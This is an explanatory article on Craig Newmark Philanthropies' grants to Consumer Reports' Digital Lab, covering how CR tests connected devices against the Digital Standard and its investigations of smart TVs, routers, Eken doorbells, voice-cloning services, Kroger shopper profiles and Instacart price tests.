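# Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Consumer Reports Digital Lab

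## The grants and the creation of the lab

Consumer Reports (CR) is an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, publishes the ratings, investigates companies and campaigns for consumer protection. It began in 1936 as Consumers Union. CR's president recalled in *From Our President* that the first issue of its magazine covered the quality of cleaning products and stockings. In June 2019 CR opened a Digital Lab to do similar work on connected devices (products such as cameras, routers and televisions that send and receive data over the internet) and on apps and online services.

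The first money for the lab came from Craig Newmark Philanthropies. Newmark founded the classified-ads website craigslist and once sat on CR's board. He set up his grantmaking organisation in 2016 and has given away more than $500 million, according to the biography of him that it publishes. He supports veterans and military families, journalism, cybersecurity education, hunger relief and pigeon rescue. When he made the gift to CR, he was best known as a patron of journalism, having given $20 million to the City University of New York's journalism school, which now bears his name.

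### Why a product tester turned to software

David Butler of CR told the IAPP, the professional association for privacy workers, that safety now included threats to a person's data as well as the risk of injury. Ben Moskowitz, the lab's first director, expected every product that CR rates to become a connected device. An internet-connected toaster can be hacked and added to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's control, and a test of how well it browns bread won't detect that. In 2018, CR had already found that certain smart televisions could be hacked, and Samsung then fixed the flaw in its sets. On privacy, Newmark said "I don't love TV watching me" in a New York Times story that the Star Tribune carried.

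Ratings also had limits, which explis why CR wanted lawyers and journalists in the lab alongside engineers. A rating helps if the buyer can understand it and has something better to buy. Justin Brookman, CR's director of privacy and technology policy, told the IAPP that nobody has time to adjust 40 settings for every company they deal with. He also doubted that a privacy score would mean much to a buyer who did not know what the company could do with the data. Moskowitz added that some markets offer no meaningful choices. In such cases, CR planned to take its test results to the companies and, if that failed, to regulators and legislators. It had done so that year when it complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Facebook's use of facial recognition.

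### The grants

Newmark funded CR's digital work before the lab existed. In 2017 CR and its partners published the Digital Standard, an open set of tests for how well digital products protect users' privacy and security. In its press release announcing the lab, Consumer Reports (2019) called Newmark's "vision and investment" essential to the standard. Neither Newmark nor CR appears to have published the amount he gave.

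Consumer Reports' audited accounts show $982,000 in unspent grants under the heading "Cyber Privacy" at the end of May 2017. The money could have come from Newmark, but CR did not name the donor. Newmark was not the only early funder. CR named the Ford Foundation as the source of a separate five-year grant for work on privacy, security and data practices, of which $1.488 million was unspent at the same date.

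| Date | Sum | Stated purpose | Co-funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Undisclosed | Developing the Digital Standard | None named |
| June 2019 | $6 million | Launching the Digital Lab | Other donors, not named at the launch |
| February 2021 | Undisclosed | Stronger privacy laws; tools that help people use their data rights | Omidyar Network |
| April 2022 | $5 million | Security labels for connected devices; evaluations of security tools; wider use of CR's Security Planner | None named |
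| October 2024 | $5 million | Tools against cyberattacks; investigations of cyber harms, AI systems and privacy; evaluations of online marketplaces and financial apps | None named |

The 2019 gift was the largest in CR's history. CR was trying to raise $25 million by 2020, according to MediaPost's *Craigslist Founder Donates $6M To 'Consumer Reports'* (2019), so Newmark supplied about a quarter of the target. CR promised to use the money to test products, examine market competition, and press for tougher privacy laws and antitrust enforcement.

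The 2021 data-rights grant was much more specific. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, gives Californians the right to see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It also lets them appoint an "authorized agent", a person or organisation, to make these requests for them. The money came from Newmark and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Consumer Reports (2021) planned to use it to study how the authorized-agent provision works and to build and test services around it. CR also planned to press for better enforcement of the law.

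By 2022 Newmark had turned his attention to cybersecurity. Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged more than $50 million to what he calls "cyber civil defense", an effort to protect Americans from cyberattack. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, managed the effort. The pledge included more than $30 million already given in earlier grants. Consumer Reports was among the new recipients and received $5 million, about a tenth of the total. It described the aim as raising consumers' "cyber savvy".

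The third large grant followed in the autumn of 2024. Roush (2024) reported it on 29 October in *Consumer Reports gets $5 million from Newmark Philanthropies*. The stated purposes now included AI. Consumer Reports promised to investigate AI systems and spoke of setting standards for products as new as AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. Neither organisation appears to have announced a further grant in 2025 or 2026. Consumer Reports' *Donors and Philanthropic Partners* lists Craig Newmark Philanthropies among donors of $100,000 or more for the financial year that ended in May 2025, but the October 2024 grant, which fell within that year, is enough to explain the listing.

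The disclosed grants total $16 million. In discussing the grants in 2019, CR and Newmark talked about the power of large technology companies and about consumer choice. In 2024, Newmark talked about "defending our country in cyberspace", and the announcement no longer mentioned antitrust.

### The lab, its people and its name

At the launch, CR was already applying the Digital Standard to printers and routers. It planned to extend it to connected home products and password managers next, and eventually to investigate data collection in every category of product and service it covers. A new advisory council of people from technology, academia and journalism, with Newmark as honorary chair, was to "help inform and direct the Lab".

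CR appointed Moskowitz on 29 July 2019. He had worked at the Mozilla Foundation, where he designed programmes with philanthropic partners, and then at the International Rescue Committee, where he helped found a research and development unit and secured more than $29 million for it (Consumer Reports, 2019). His experience in building programmes and raising money suited a unit that had a large first gift and no guarantee of a second. The first posts CR advertised under him were for a test project leader, a deputy content editor and an associate communications director, which fits the plan to combine testing with publicity.

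By April 2022 the lab had grown to 23 positions, which Consumer Reports described as "across CR". The phrase suggests a group spread through the organisation's testing, editorial and policy departments more than a separate laboratory.

Consumer Reports (CR) seems to have stopped using the Digital Lab name between April 2022 and October 2024, without announcing a change. In early 2021 the lab had its own web address and a named director, and CR still called it the Digital Lab in April 2022. CR announced the October 2024 grant under the heading "Innovation at Consumer Reports", without using the lab's name. Moskowitz's monthly "Lab notes" from 2020 are now on the same Innovation site, alongside CR's newer work. Funders used the old name for longer. The Ford Foundation's grant to the "Digital Lab", for example, ran until February 2026.

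It is unclear who runs the unit now. Marta Tellado, the CR chief executive who worked out the original plan with Newmark, had announced by October 2024 that she would step down, and Phil Radford succeeded her in 2025, according to Wikipedia's article *Consumer Reports*.

### How large the grants are, and what they paid for

The Newmark money is small relative to CR's budget. Consumer Reports' *Financials* lists $244.4 million in revenue and support for the year to May 2025, about 85% of it from subscriptions and other sales. Wikipedia gives a slightly lower total of $238 million. Newmark's $16 million, spread over the six financial years from June 2019, averages about $2.7 million a year, or about 1% of CR's income.

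That comparison understates the importance of Newmark's grants, because most of CR's income goes on producing and selling its publications and on running the organisation. A fairer comparison is with the money that donors give CR for particular purposes. CR received $9.3 million of such grants in the year to May 2022, $2.6 million the next year, $3.1 million the year after and $6.4 million in the year to May 2025. Newmark's $5 million grants came in the two highest years. By comparison, Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements 2023* lists $4.2 million for testing everything from cars to mattresses, excluding the testers' salaries.

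Other foundations gave less, but some of their money was more flexible. The Ford Foundation gave the lab $1.325 million, with $1 million in March 2022 and $325,000 in September 2024, according to its *Core support to the Digital Lab to safeguard consumers*. The Packard Foundation's *Consumer Reports Inc* lists a 2026 grant of $450,000 over three years to CR's AI program. Both foundations gave "core support", which the recipient can spend on running the programme without tying it to a single project. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the lab's first five fellows, outside researchers whom Consumer Reports (2020) named in September 2020 to study subjects such as connected devices and data brokers.

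Sloan backed the fellows, but a reader who knows that Newmark's gift launched the lab would naturally credit Newmark for their research. Most of the lab's work has no funding notice to correct such a mistake.

CR's bookkeeping makes the money harder to trace. It listed the Ford grant and the "Cyber Privacy" money separately in 2017 and 2018, but later combined its digital grants into one fund, "Digital Privacy & Rights". Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements 2022* lists an unspent balance of $3.988 million in May 2021 and $6.962 million a year later, with a new $5 million grant in between. The opening balance and the new grant total $8.988 million, so CR must have spent at least $2.026 million that year, and more if other digital grants came in. By May 2023 the balance had fallen to $4.494 million, so CR had spent at least another $2.468 million. A year later, CR's restricted funds for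 all purposes totaled only $2.8 million. The digital fund was therefore much depleted when the 2024 grant arrived.

These figures give only a rough rate of spending. They do not show whether Newmark, Ford or Omidyar paid for a given test of a video doorbell, and such a test also uses laboratories and staff that subscribers pay for. In October 2024 Consumer Reports (CR) listed more than 1,500 models of products, apps and services that it had tested "since this initial investment", but that wording does not establish that the gift paid for the tests. A project can be credited to one grant with any confidence only where CR or a funder names its backer.

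### Can the donor influence the findings?

CR's reputation depends on having no reason to please anyone it judges. It takes no advertising and pays for every product it tests. Under the gift rules set out in its accounts, it does not knowingly accept contributions from businesses that present a real or perceived conflict of interest. It accepts money from individuals and foundations if the gift raises no conflict. A foundation must also have a mission that fits CR's values and no direct or indirect ties to a corporation.

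Newmark is an awkward case for these rules because he is a former CR board member and the honorary chair of a council that CR set up to help direct the work he funds. He also founded craigslist, an online marketplace, and the 2024 grant pays in part for evaluations of online marketplaces. Newmark has retired from craigslist, and an honorary chair may well have no say over what CR tests or publishes. CR could easily explain what powers the council has and how it applied its conflict rule to Newmark, but it does not appear to have done so publicly.

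Newmark describes a hands-off approach. The Craig Newmark Philanthropies home page quotes him as saying that he finds people who are good at their jobs, gives them resources and then gets "outta their way". Nothing in the public record of the grants contradicts him. The New York Times story and the IAPP's report on the launch raised no objection to the tie and quoted no critics of it. This is weak reassurance, because reporters covering a new gift seldom look for critics. No published criticism has surfaced since.

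A donor's influence here, if any, is more likely to be on CR's choice of subjects than on its results. The stated purposes of the grants moved from market power to cybersecurity as Newmark's own giving did. CR may have wanted to make that change anyway, but restricted money lets a donor decide which questions CR can afford to study, even if he never sees a draft of the findings.

CR has a larger commercial interest to manage. In the year to May 2023 it earned $21.5 million in "other revenue", double the figure of five years earlier and more than all of Newmark's disclosed grants combined. Most of this, according to CR, is referral fees, a share of the sale when a reader follows a link from CR and buys the product. The rest includes licence fees for CR's content, test data and "CR Recommended" mark. In 2022 CR proposed basing security labels for connected devices on that mark, and Newmark's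 money paid for exploring the idea. Such a label could one day earn CR fees from the companies whose security it judges, which seems a more serious test of its independence than an honorary chairman.

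## How connected products are tested

CR tests connected devices against the 2017 Digital Standard. According to *What is the Digital Standard?*, by the think tank New America, CR developed it with three other organisations: Disconnect, which makes software that blocks online trackers; Ranking Digital Rights, a New America project that grades technology companies on privacy and free expression; and the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, which analyses finished software for signs of unsafe programming. Aspiration, which helps nonprofits use technology, assisted them.

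### The structure of the Standard

The Digital Standard starts from four principles. Products should be secure and keep consumers' information private. Buyers should be able to alter, fix or resell what they own. Companies should behave ethically, a principle that covers free expression, accessibility and protection from harassment.

New America counts 35 tests. Each begins with a criterion, a plain statement from the buyer's point of view, such as "I can resell the product to someone and it will still work." Each criterion has indicators below it, which are narrower claims that a tester can check. For resale, the new owner must get every function of the original product, and the company must not restrict the transfer. Most tests also outline a procedure for checking the indicators.

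In The Digital Standard, a coloured mark beside each criterion shows whether it is "well understood", "under development" or "under discussion". Consumer Reports (2018) submitted the full text to PrivacyCon, a research conference run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In that version, the tests of privacy policies were well understood, encryption and passwords were under development, and repair and resale were under discussion. Some criteria had no indicators, including personal safety, which covers whether a company helps its users protect themselves from abuse and harassment. CR's best-known case, in 2024, concerned a doorbell camera that a stalker could take over.

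### The encryption test, step by step

Product designers and manufacturers told New America's Open Technology Institute (OTI) that the Standard gave them too little guidance on how to run the tests. The encryption procedure in the 2018 text, for example, consisted only of reading what the company had published and inspecting the product's traffic for SSL, an early protocol for encrypting internet connections. OTI wrote the missing instructions with money from Craig Newmark Philanthropies. *The Digital Standard Testing Handbook* (Meysenburg, Schulman and Thompson, 2020) sets out the steps for each test and the rules for grading it. CR has its own protocols, but the handbook is a public account of how a tester gets from a criterion to a verdict.

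The criterion for encryption is that a user's information is "encrypted so that it can't be easily read or used by attackers". It has five indicators. Suppose that the product is a baby monitor with an Android app:

1. **Encryption in transit.** The tester looks for the company's own account of its encryption. The monitor passes if the company names the type and says that it is on by default, and gets a partial pass if the company mentions encryption without details. The tester then connects the phone to a router that records all traffic, uses the app as a parent would, and opens the recording in Wireshark, a free program for inspecting network traffic. The app passes if it uses TLS, the modern successor to SSL, or another recognised form of encryption. SSL now fails.
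2. **Unique keys.** The tester opens and closes the app several times and compares the first messages of each connection. Certain random values in them should change, which indicates that the app and the server have agreed on new keys.
3. **End-to-end encryption.** This kind of encryption prevents even the company from reading what users send each other. The tester looks for it in the settings. If users can't share anything through the app, the indicator does not apply.
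4. **End-to-end encryption by default.** The tester checks whether the setting is already on for a new user.
5. **Encryption in storage.** The tester lists the files that the app has recently written to the phone and opens them. Readable passwords or customer details mean a fail. Readable settings that identify nobody do not.

A monitor can pass all five checks and still be unsafe. The traffic check establishes that the app uses TLS, but not that it verifies the server's identity. An app that accepts a forged certificate would pass, yet an attacker on the network could read all its traffic.

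### Where testers can disagree

OTI tried its handbook on a smart lock, a pressure cooker and a baby monitor. Its later evaluation of the Standard, *Reflecting on the Digital Standard* (Thompson, Meysenburg and Schulman, 2020), describes the Standard as "extremely valuable" but hard to apply consistently. A few of the 35 tests were still unfinished. The Standard also had no scoring rules, so OTI had to invent its own grades of pass, partial pass, fail and not applicable.

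The Digital Standard also gave all its indicators equal weight, so a company's description of its encryption counted as much as the encryption itself, and the right to repair a product counted as much as strong authentication. Some indicators were subjective, such as the requirement that a privacy policy be "understandable". Experts disagree about whether a short policy or a complete one serves readers better. The test for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, could be too rigid. The baby monitor OTI tested failed a strict reading of it, even though the monitor gave similar protection by requiring the camera and handset to be on the same secured Wi-Fi network.

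Outside testers cannot verify some other indicators. The Standard expects a company to disclose every way it uses a customer's data. A tester can read the policy and watch where the data goes, but cannot see what the company does with it afterwards. Thompson and colleagues also had to fail companies that might well delete data properly but did not say so publicly. OTI could not extract the software inside the smart lock without expensive equipment, so its code checks covered only the phone app.

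OTI was only partly independent. Newmark's foundation paid for the evaluation as well as the handbook, and Ranking Digital Rights belonged to the same think tank as OTI. These ties matter little because OTI's criticisms are specific. The main consequence of the flaws it found is that two organisations can apply the Digital Standard to the same camera and reach different verdicts, so a score is comparable only with others that the same team produced under the same rules.

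### Whether CR still revises the Standard

Consumer Reports says on its Innovation site, on a page titled *The Digital Standard*, that it updates the Standard every quarter. The Standard's separate website, also titled *The Digital Standard*, has a copyright notice dated 2016 to 2020.

The Standard's text changed in its early years. The 2018 version had four indicators for encryption and four for passwords. By September 2020, OTI was using a version with five indicators for encryption and 15 for authentication, a test that had replaced the one for passwords. Yet in December 2020, Thompson and colleagues wrote that the Standard was "not regularly updated". Neither site gives a date for any later revision.

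The claim of quarterly updates looks doubtful, although an outdated copyright line is weak evidence on its own and CR was still testing products against the Standard in 2025. CR may be revising its internal protocols without changing the public text. If so, a manufacturer that builds to the published Standard could be following outdated criteria.

### From purchase to published result

CR's security tests usually begin within its ordinary ratings programme. It buys popular models in a category, and its engineers assess their privacy and security along with everything else they test. Consumer Reports' *How CR’s Testing Team is Boosting Security* lists software updates, the promised support period and authentication among the checks.

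The Standard and OTI's handbook describe such checks. A tester tries weak passwords such as "12345678", then enters at least ten wrong ones to see whether the app blocks further guesses. The tester also checks whether updates install automatically or, failing that, whether the product alerts its owner to them. For part of the policy checks, the tester can record the internet addresses that a product contacts and compare the companies that receive data with those named in the privacy policy.

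When the engineers find a vulnerability, they privately send the maker a report. If the maker fixes it, the engineers test the product again. CR sometimes publishes its findings before the maker has fixed the problem. In an earlier test of 24 video doorbells, CR found 11 vulnerabilities, and makers had fixed only one when it published, according to Techdirt's *Consumer Reports Study Shows Many 'Smart' Doorbells Are Dumb, Lack Basic Security*. CR named the affected models but withheld the details that would have helped an attacker.

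In 2018, CR published these results separately and left them out of its television ratings. Consumer Reports' *Smart TVs* explains that by 2020 CR had added data privacy and data security to the overall rating, but CR does not appear to have published their weight. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a television with poor security but an excellent picture could still rank near the top. CR also has a "Don't Buy: Safety Risk" label for products with serious flaws.

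Test results can also become outdated. On its page for a Roku streaming player, Consumer Reports warns that its results apply only to the version of firmware, the device's built-in software, that it tested. A toaster performs much the same a year after testing, but a connected camera may have had several updates by then, any of which could fix a security flaw or introduce one.

Consumer Reports (CR) says it does almost all its work with companies on vulnerabilities privately. The cases below are ones it chose to describe, so they can't show how often manufacturers ignore CR.

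### Smart televisions, 2018

Televisions were the first products CR tested against the Standard. CR and its partners examined sets from Samsung, TCL, LG, Sony and Vizio on more than 200 indicators. Consumer Reports (2018) announced that Samsung's televisions and those that ran Roku's software, including TCL's, had a flaw that let a hacker with modest skills change the channel, turn up the volume, play YouTube videos or disconnect the set from Wi-Fi. The flaw did not let anyone spy on viewers or steal their information.

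The attack worked through another device in the home. Samsung's phone app normally sent commands to the television through Samsung's servers, but the television also obeyed commands sent directly by any device on the home network. CR's engineers built a web page that, when opened on a phone or laptop on that network, made the device send commands to the television. A real attacker could have emailed a link to such a page from anywhere.

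Samsung updated its 2018 models, and CR's engineers found that their attack no longer worked. Consumer Reports said Samsung planned a similar update for its 2017 sets that autumn. Samsung had already fixed other problems CR had found, including its televisions sending Google searches without standard encryption.

According to Fortune (2018), Roku called the finding a mischaracterisation of a feature because it had deliberately let outside apps control its devices. The company denied any security risk, although its spokeswoman conceded that a user could click on something harmful, according to WGBH's *Consumer Reports Says Roku, Samsung Smart TVs Have Security Vulnerabilities* (2018). Owners could turn the feature off, but they would also lose Roku's own app.

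Robert Richter, who headed CR's privacy and security testing, agreed with Roku that the risk was low and was more troubled by how easy the flaw was to find. But an intended feature can still be insecure, and Roku later said it would block third-party apps while keeping its own. CR does not appear to have published a retest of that change.

The privacy problems were harder to fix, and no firmware update would remove them, because the televisions were working as their makers intended. All five brands collected detailed information about their users. Their televisions can identify what is on the screen through automatic content recognition, which compares the picture with a library of known programmes. Makers can use the results to target advertising. Viewers who refused even the basic privacy policy could not stream at all.

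In March 2020 CR interviewed 16 volunteers about their televisions' privacy settings, and none had read the whole user agreement during setup. The sample is tiny, but it suggests why a good mark for a clear policy may do little for a television's owner.

### Routers and a camera that sent secrets in the open

CR's engineers found that several Asus routers sent Wi-Fi names and passwords as plain text within the home and over the public internet, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read them. Asus agreed to fix the problem, but its first attempt disguised the data with Base64 and MD5, neither of which is encryption.

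Base64 is an encoding, a public rule for rewriting data in a different set of characters. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", and anyone can turn it back. MD5 is a hash function, which converts data of any length into a fixed-length string. Nobody can simply reverse it, but it is so fast to compute that an attacker can quickly hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. Security engineers have long considered it obsolete. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, so that only someone with the right key can recover it.

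CR retested after Asus's original promise and told the company that the password information was still visible. In a test on 30 September 2025, CR's engineers no longer saw passwords in plain text, Base64 or MD5. CR inferred that Asus had adopted modern encryption, but Asus did not answer its request for comment.

The Tenda AX3000 EX12 mesh router had a similar fault. Its app sent the administrator's password, the network name and the serial number unencrypted to an Alibaba server in Singapore, along with the wrong passwords people typed when trying to log in. Wrong passwords can be as valuable as the right one, since people often enter the password of another account by mistake. CR reported the fault in April 2024, Tenda replied within two weeks, and CR confirmed the fix in July.

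In 2025 the engineers recovered a picture of their laboratory from the recorded traffic of an Aqara G5 Pro security camera, because the camera was sending small preview images over the internet without encryption. Aqara promised to move the transfers to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, by mid-October and to encrypt the images themselves by the end of that month. CR tested the update and found that it worked.

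### The Eken doorbells

Eken's video doorbells were a more dangerous case. Steve Blair and David Della Rocca, two CR test engineers, were evaluating doorbells for the ratings when they noticed models from Eken and Tuck seemed identical, down to the plain white box. They found at least ten more apparent copies under other names, all of which used the Aiwit app. CR bought two of them, from Fishbot and Rakeblue, and found the same flaws.

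The doorbells sent the home's internet address and Wi-Fi name without encryption. *These Video Doorbells Have Terrible Security. Amazon Sells Them Anyway* (Consumer Reports, 2024) explains that they were also easy to hijack. A stalker could create an Aiwit account, walk up to the door, hold down the button and pair the doorbell with a phone. The owner would get an email and could pair the doorbell again, but by then the stalker would have seen its serial number. With that number, the stalker could keep downloading still images from the camera without a password or an account, and the owner would get no warning. From 2,923 miles away, Blair used the serial number of a colleague's doorbell to obtain a picture of her waving.

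CR got no reply from Eken before publishing on 29 February 2024. Amazon listings for the Eken and Tuck versions generated more than 4,200 sales that January, and some carried an "Amazon's Choice" badge even after CR warned Amazon. Temu said it had removed the doorbells, but lookalikes remained on its site. Amazon, Sears and Shein did not answer CR's questions.

Publication of CR's findings prompted Eken's representatives to meet with CR's test engineers before the company released a fix (Consumer Reports, 2024). The new firmware reached all four of CR's test samples automatically, and the engineers confirmed that it fixed the security flaws. CR then removed its "Don't Buy" labels. *Eken Fixes Security Issues in Doorbell Cameras* (Consumer Reports) notes that by mid-April the seven brands CR had identified were gone from the five retailers' sites, but Amazon was selling similar-looking doorbells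 as Aiwit and Sunnyjane. CR rates models under their brand names, and sellers in this market can change a product's name faster than CR can test it.

On 19 April 2024, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise wireless equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, wrote to Eken's American agent with questions about privacy and eavesdropping. The postal service returned the letter. The address Eken had given was a rented mailbox that had closed in 2019. The FCC had also emailed the agent, an Eken employee and the company's customer support, but received no answer to its questions.

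CR's investigation prompted an FCC inquiry, and in November the FCC proposed fining Eken $734,872. Reuters' *FCC proposes fining Chinese video doorbell manufacturer after security concerns raised* (2024) confirmed the amount and the link to reports of the flaws. But the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) bases the penalty on the false address in three of Eken's applications and on Eken's failure to answer, not on the insecure doorbells themselves.

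It is also unclear whether Eken will ever pay the proposed fine. The FCC had earlier fined another Chinese company, C.T.S. Technology, $34.9 million and had not collected it. In July 2026 the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026), in a case against a different company, still cited the Eken penalty as proposed, and no final order appears to have followed. The FCC also began an audit of hundreds of equipment certifications tied to the same American agent, according to Consumer Reports, and this may have a wider effect than the fine.

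## How algorithms and AI products are examined

CR tests algorithms from the outside, because an algorithm that sets a price or answers a question usually runs on the company's own servers. A tester sees only the output, and the next customer may see something different. With a router, by contrast, an engineer can record everything it sends and get much the same result the next day. To examine an algorithm, CR signs up as a customer, asks a company for the file it keeps on somebody, or gets many people to ask for the same thing at the same moment.

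CR came to algorithms partly through personal finance. By 2023 it had adapted the Digital Standard to judge finance apps. Delicia Reynolds Hand of CR told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast (2023) that half of the new principles followed regulation (privacy, safety and transparency) and half concerned the customer's experience, such as an app's effect on financial wellbeing. Consumer Reports' *Comment Letter on Treasury RFI on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024), sent to the US Treasury in August, warns that a model which opens credit to people with short credit histories can also entrench bias against some groups. The letter does not measure this risk. A tester would need a lender's decisions on thousands of applicants to do so, and lenders rarely give outsiders those records.

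Newmark's third large grant, in October 2024, included AI systems among its subjects. Over the next 14 months, CR published three studies of AI and algorithms that drew wide attention.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning software makes an artificial copy of a person's voice from a recording. Scammers use it to impersonate relatives in trouble. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, got a call from someone who sounded like his son, crying and saying he was in jail after a car crash. Schildhorn was about to send money when his real son called.

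CR's policy staff reviewed voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Grace Gedye, CR's policy analyst for AI issues, announced the results on 10 March 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four of the six companies failed to take basic steps to prevent cloning a voice without the speaker's consent. eWEEK (2025) named Descript and Resemble AI as the two with meaningful safeguards. The other four relied on self-attestation, in which customers declare that they have the right to use a voice, a declaration a fraudster can make as easily as a legitimate customer.

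CR wanted companies to confirm consent by technical means, such as having the speaker record a statement for that purpose. It also recommended watermarking the audio so others could identify it as AI-generated. It argued that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law. CR took the findings to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 and delivered a petition to the FTC. The petition had more than 75,000 signatures, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

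None of the four companies appears to have announced new consent checks in response. The only later evidence concerns Speechify. In July 2026, 16 months after CR's review, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an association of consumer groups, asked federal and state regulators to investigate the company for failing to prevent foreseeable harm. The complaint is an accusation, not a test, but it suggests that Speechify had still not satisfied its critics.

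CR has not published a second review, and it needs one because AI companies can replace a model within weeks and change a sign-up form overnight. The March 2025 findings are poor evidence of what any of the six products does now, including the two that did well.

### Kroger's files on its shoppers

For its May 2025 investigation of Kroger, CR used Oregon's new privacy act to learn what the supermarket infers about its customers, which signing up for a loyalty card would not have shown. The act lets residents ask a company for the data it holds on them. Hazem Salem, an electrical engineer who lives near Portland, made such a request to Kroger, which owns his local Fred Meyer store. CR obtained the resulting 62-page profile.

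Most of Kroger's profile of Salem was wrong. According to Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*, it listed him as a woman in a household of two, with a high school education and an income of about $66,000. He is a married father with a college degree and a six-figure income. The Record's *Kroger using loyalty program to package, sell customer data* quotes Consumer Reports as saying that Kroger's "income predictor" could "differ markedly from reality".

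CR argued that such errors might deprive a shopper of discounts, but Salem's file can't establish that. Kroger replied that it personalises offers, not prices, and that past purchases matter most in choosing them, though it may also use demographic or online behavioural data. The company had classed Salem as "non-loyal", which could simply be because he buys most of his food elsewhere. A wrong income might even have helped him, if Kroger sent better coupons to people it thought were poorer. To find out, CR would have had to compare the offers sent to shoppers with similar purchases but different profiles, and it set out only one profile in detail.

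The evidence on the sale of data is firmer because it came from Kroger. The company acknowledged to Salem in writing that it might have sent his report to more than 50 companies, including two tobacco companies and one of the country's largest data brokers. Kroger has about 63 million customers and ties more than 95% of transactions to a loyalty card, so one customer's file is evidence of a practice that affects a great many people, though it doesn't show how often the profiles are wrong.

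Derek Kravitz, an investigative journalist on CR's special projects team, reported the story. CR's campaigners then pressed Kroger to stop selling and sharing shoppers' data, give all loyalty members the same discounts and honour shelf prices at the till. They held an online event with UFCW Local 3000, a union that represents Kroger workers. Kroger could fairly object that CR both investigated it and campaigned with its workers' union, but Salem's file would still contain errors. Kroger does not seem to have agreed to the demands.

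### Instacart's price tests

For its Instacart investigation, CR had many shoppers look up the same products at the same store at the same time. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, had bought Eversight in 2022, whose software lets retailers try out different prices on different customers. CR investigated with Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank that also campaigns, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit journalism organisation that the Associated Press describes as a progressive advocacy group. Kravitz wrote CR's article. Angel Han and Alan Smith, CR's two authors on the joint report, work on its campaigns and with its volunteers. The method came from Community Reports, CR's participatory research wing, which had earlier asked volunteers to send in their broadband bills.

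Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025 at five stores in four cities. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same store and filled their carts with the same 18 to 20 items. They took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. In the fifth, volunteers did this in person in a conference room in Washington. The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions, because the rest had missing items, wrong sizes or other faults. CBS News reported that all 437 people were exposed to price experiments, but an analysis of 193 submissions can't support that claim.

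About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on who was looking. The differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket, as the published totals show:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
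| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

These gaps average 6.3%, a little below the "about 7%" in the report, perhaps because a few shoppers had totals outside the main groups. The report applies its 7% to $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a household of four adults spends on groceries in a year, and gets about $1,200. That is how much more a household would pay over a year if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. The extra cost would be much smaller for a household whose totals varied.

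The design rules out several innocent explanations for the price differences. Everyone shopped at the same time, so a change in demand could not have caused them. The researchers set up the orders to keep delivery costs out of the prices. People in the same room still saw different prices, so their location was not the cause either.

The study could not determine why a particular shopper got a particular price. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender and income and, at the Target stores, by past use of Instacart. They also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. This only weakly supports Instacart's account, because with fewer than 40 usable shoppers per store on average, the tests would probably have missed a modest effect. The volunteers were not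 a representative sample. The study also had no control group of accounts identical except for one trait, such as purchase history, which would have directly tested whether Instacart used that trait.

Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. It said only ten retail partners took part and most customers saw the standard price. It added that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge, and said its tests on those prices had ended.

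CR and its partners have sometimes overstated the findings. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides for a United Nations working group, answers the claim that most customers see the standard price with the figure that 92% paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle store alone. In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. The two claims also don't conflict, since the standard price need not be the lowest one. The slides are stronger on Eversight's patents, which describe grouping customers by age, income and buying behaviour. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open.

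CR published the study on 9 December 2025. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that on 22 December Instacart stopped all tests of item prices, a service it had offered since 2023, and admitted that the tests had left some people "questioning the prices they see". Few of CR's digital investigations have had such a quick and visible effect. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts. That exception is worth watching because the study also found that some shoppers saw the same sale price beside different "original" prices. All of them could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but its supposed original price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

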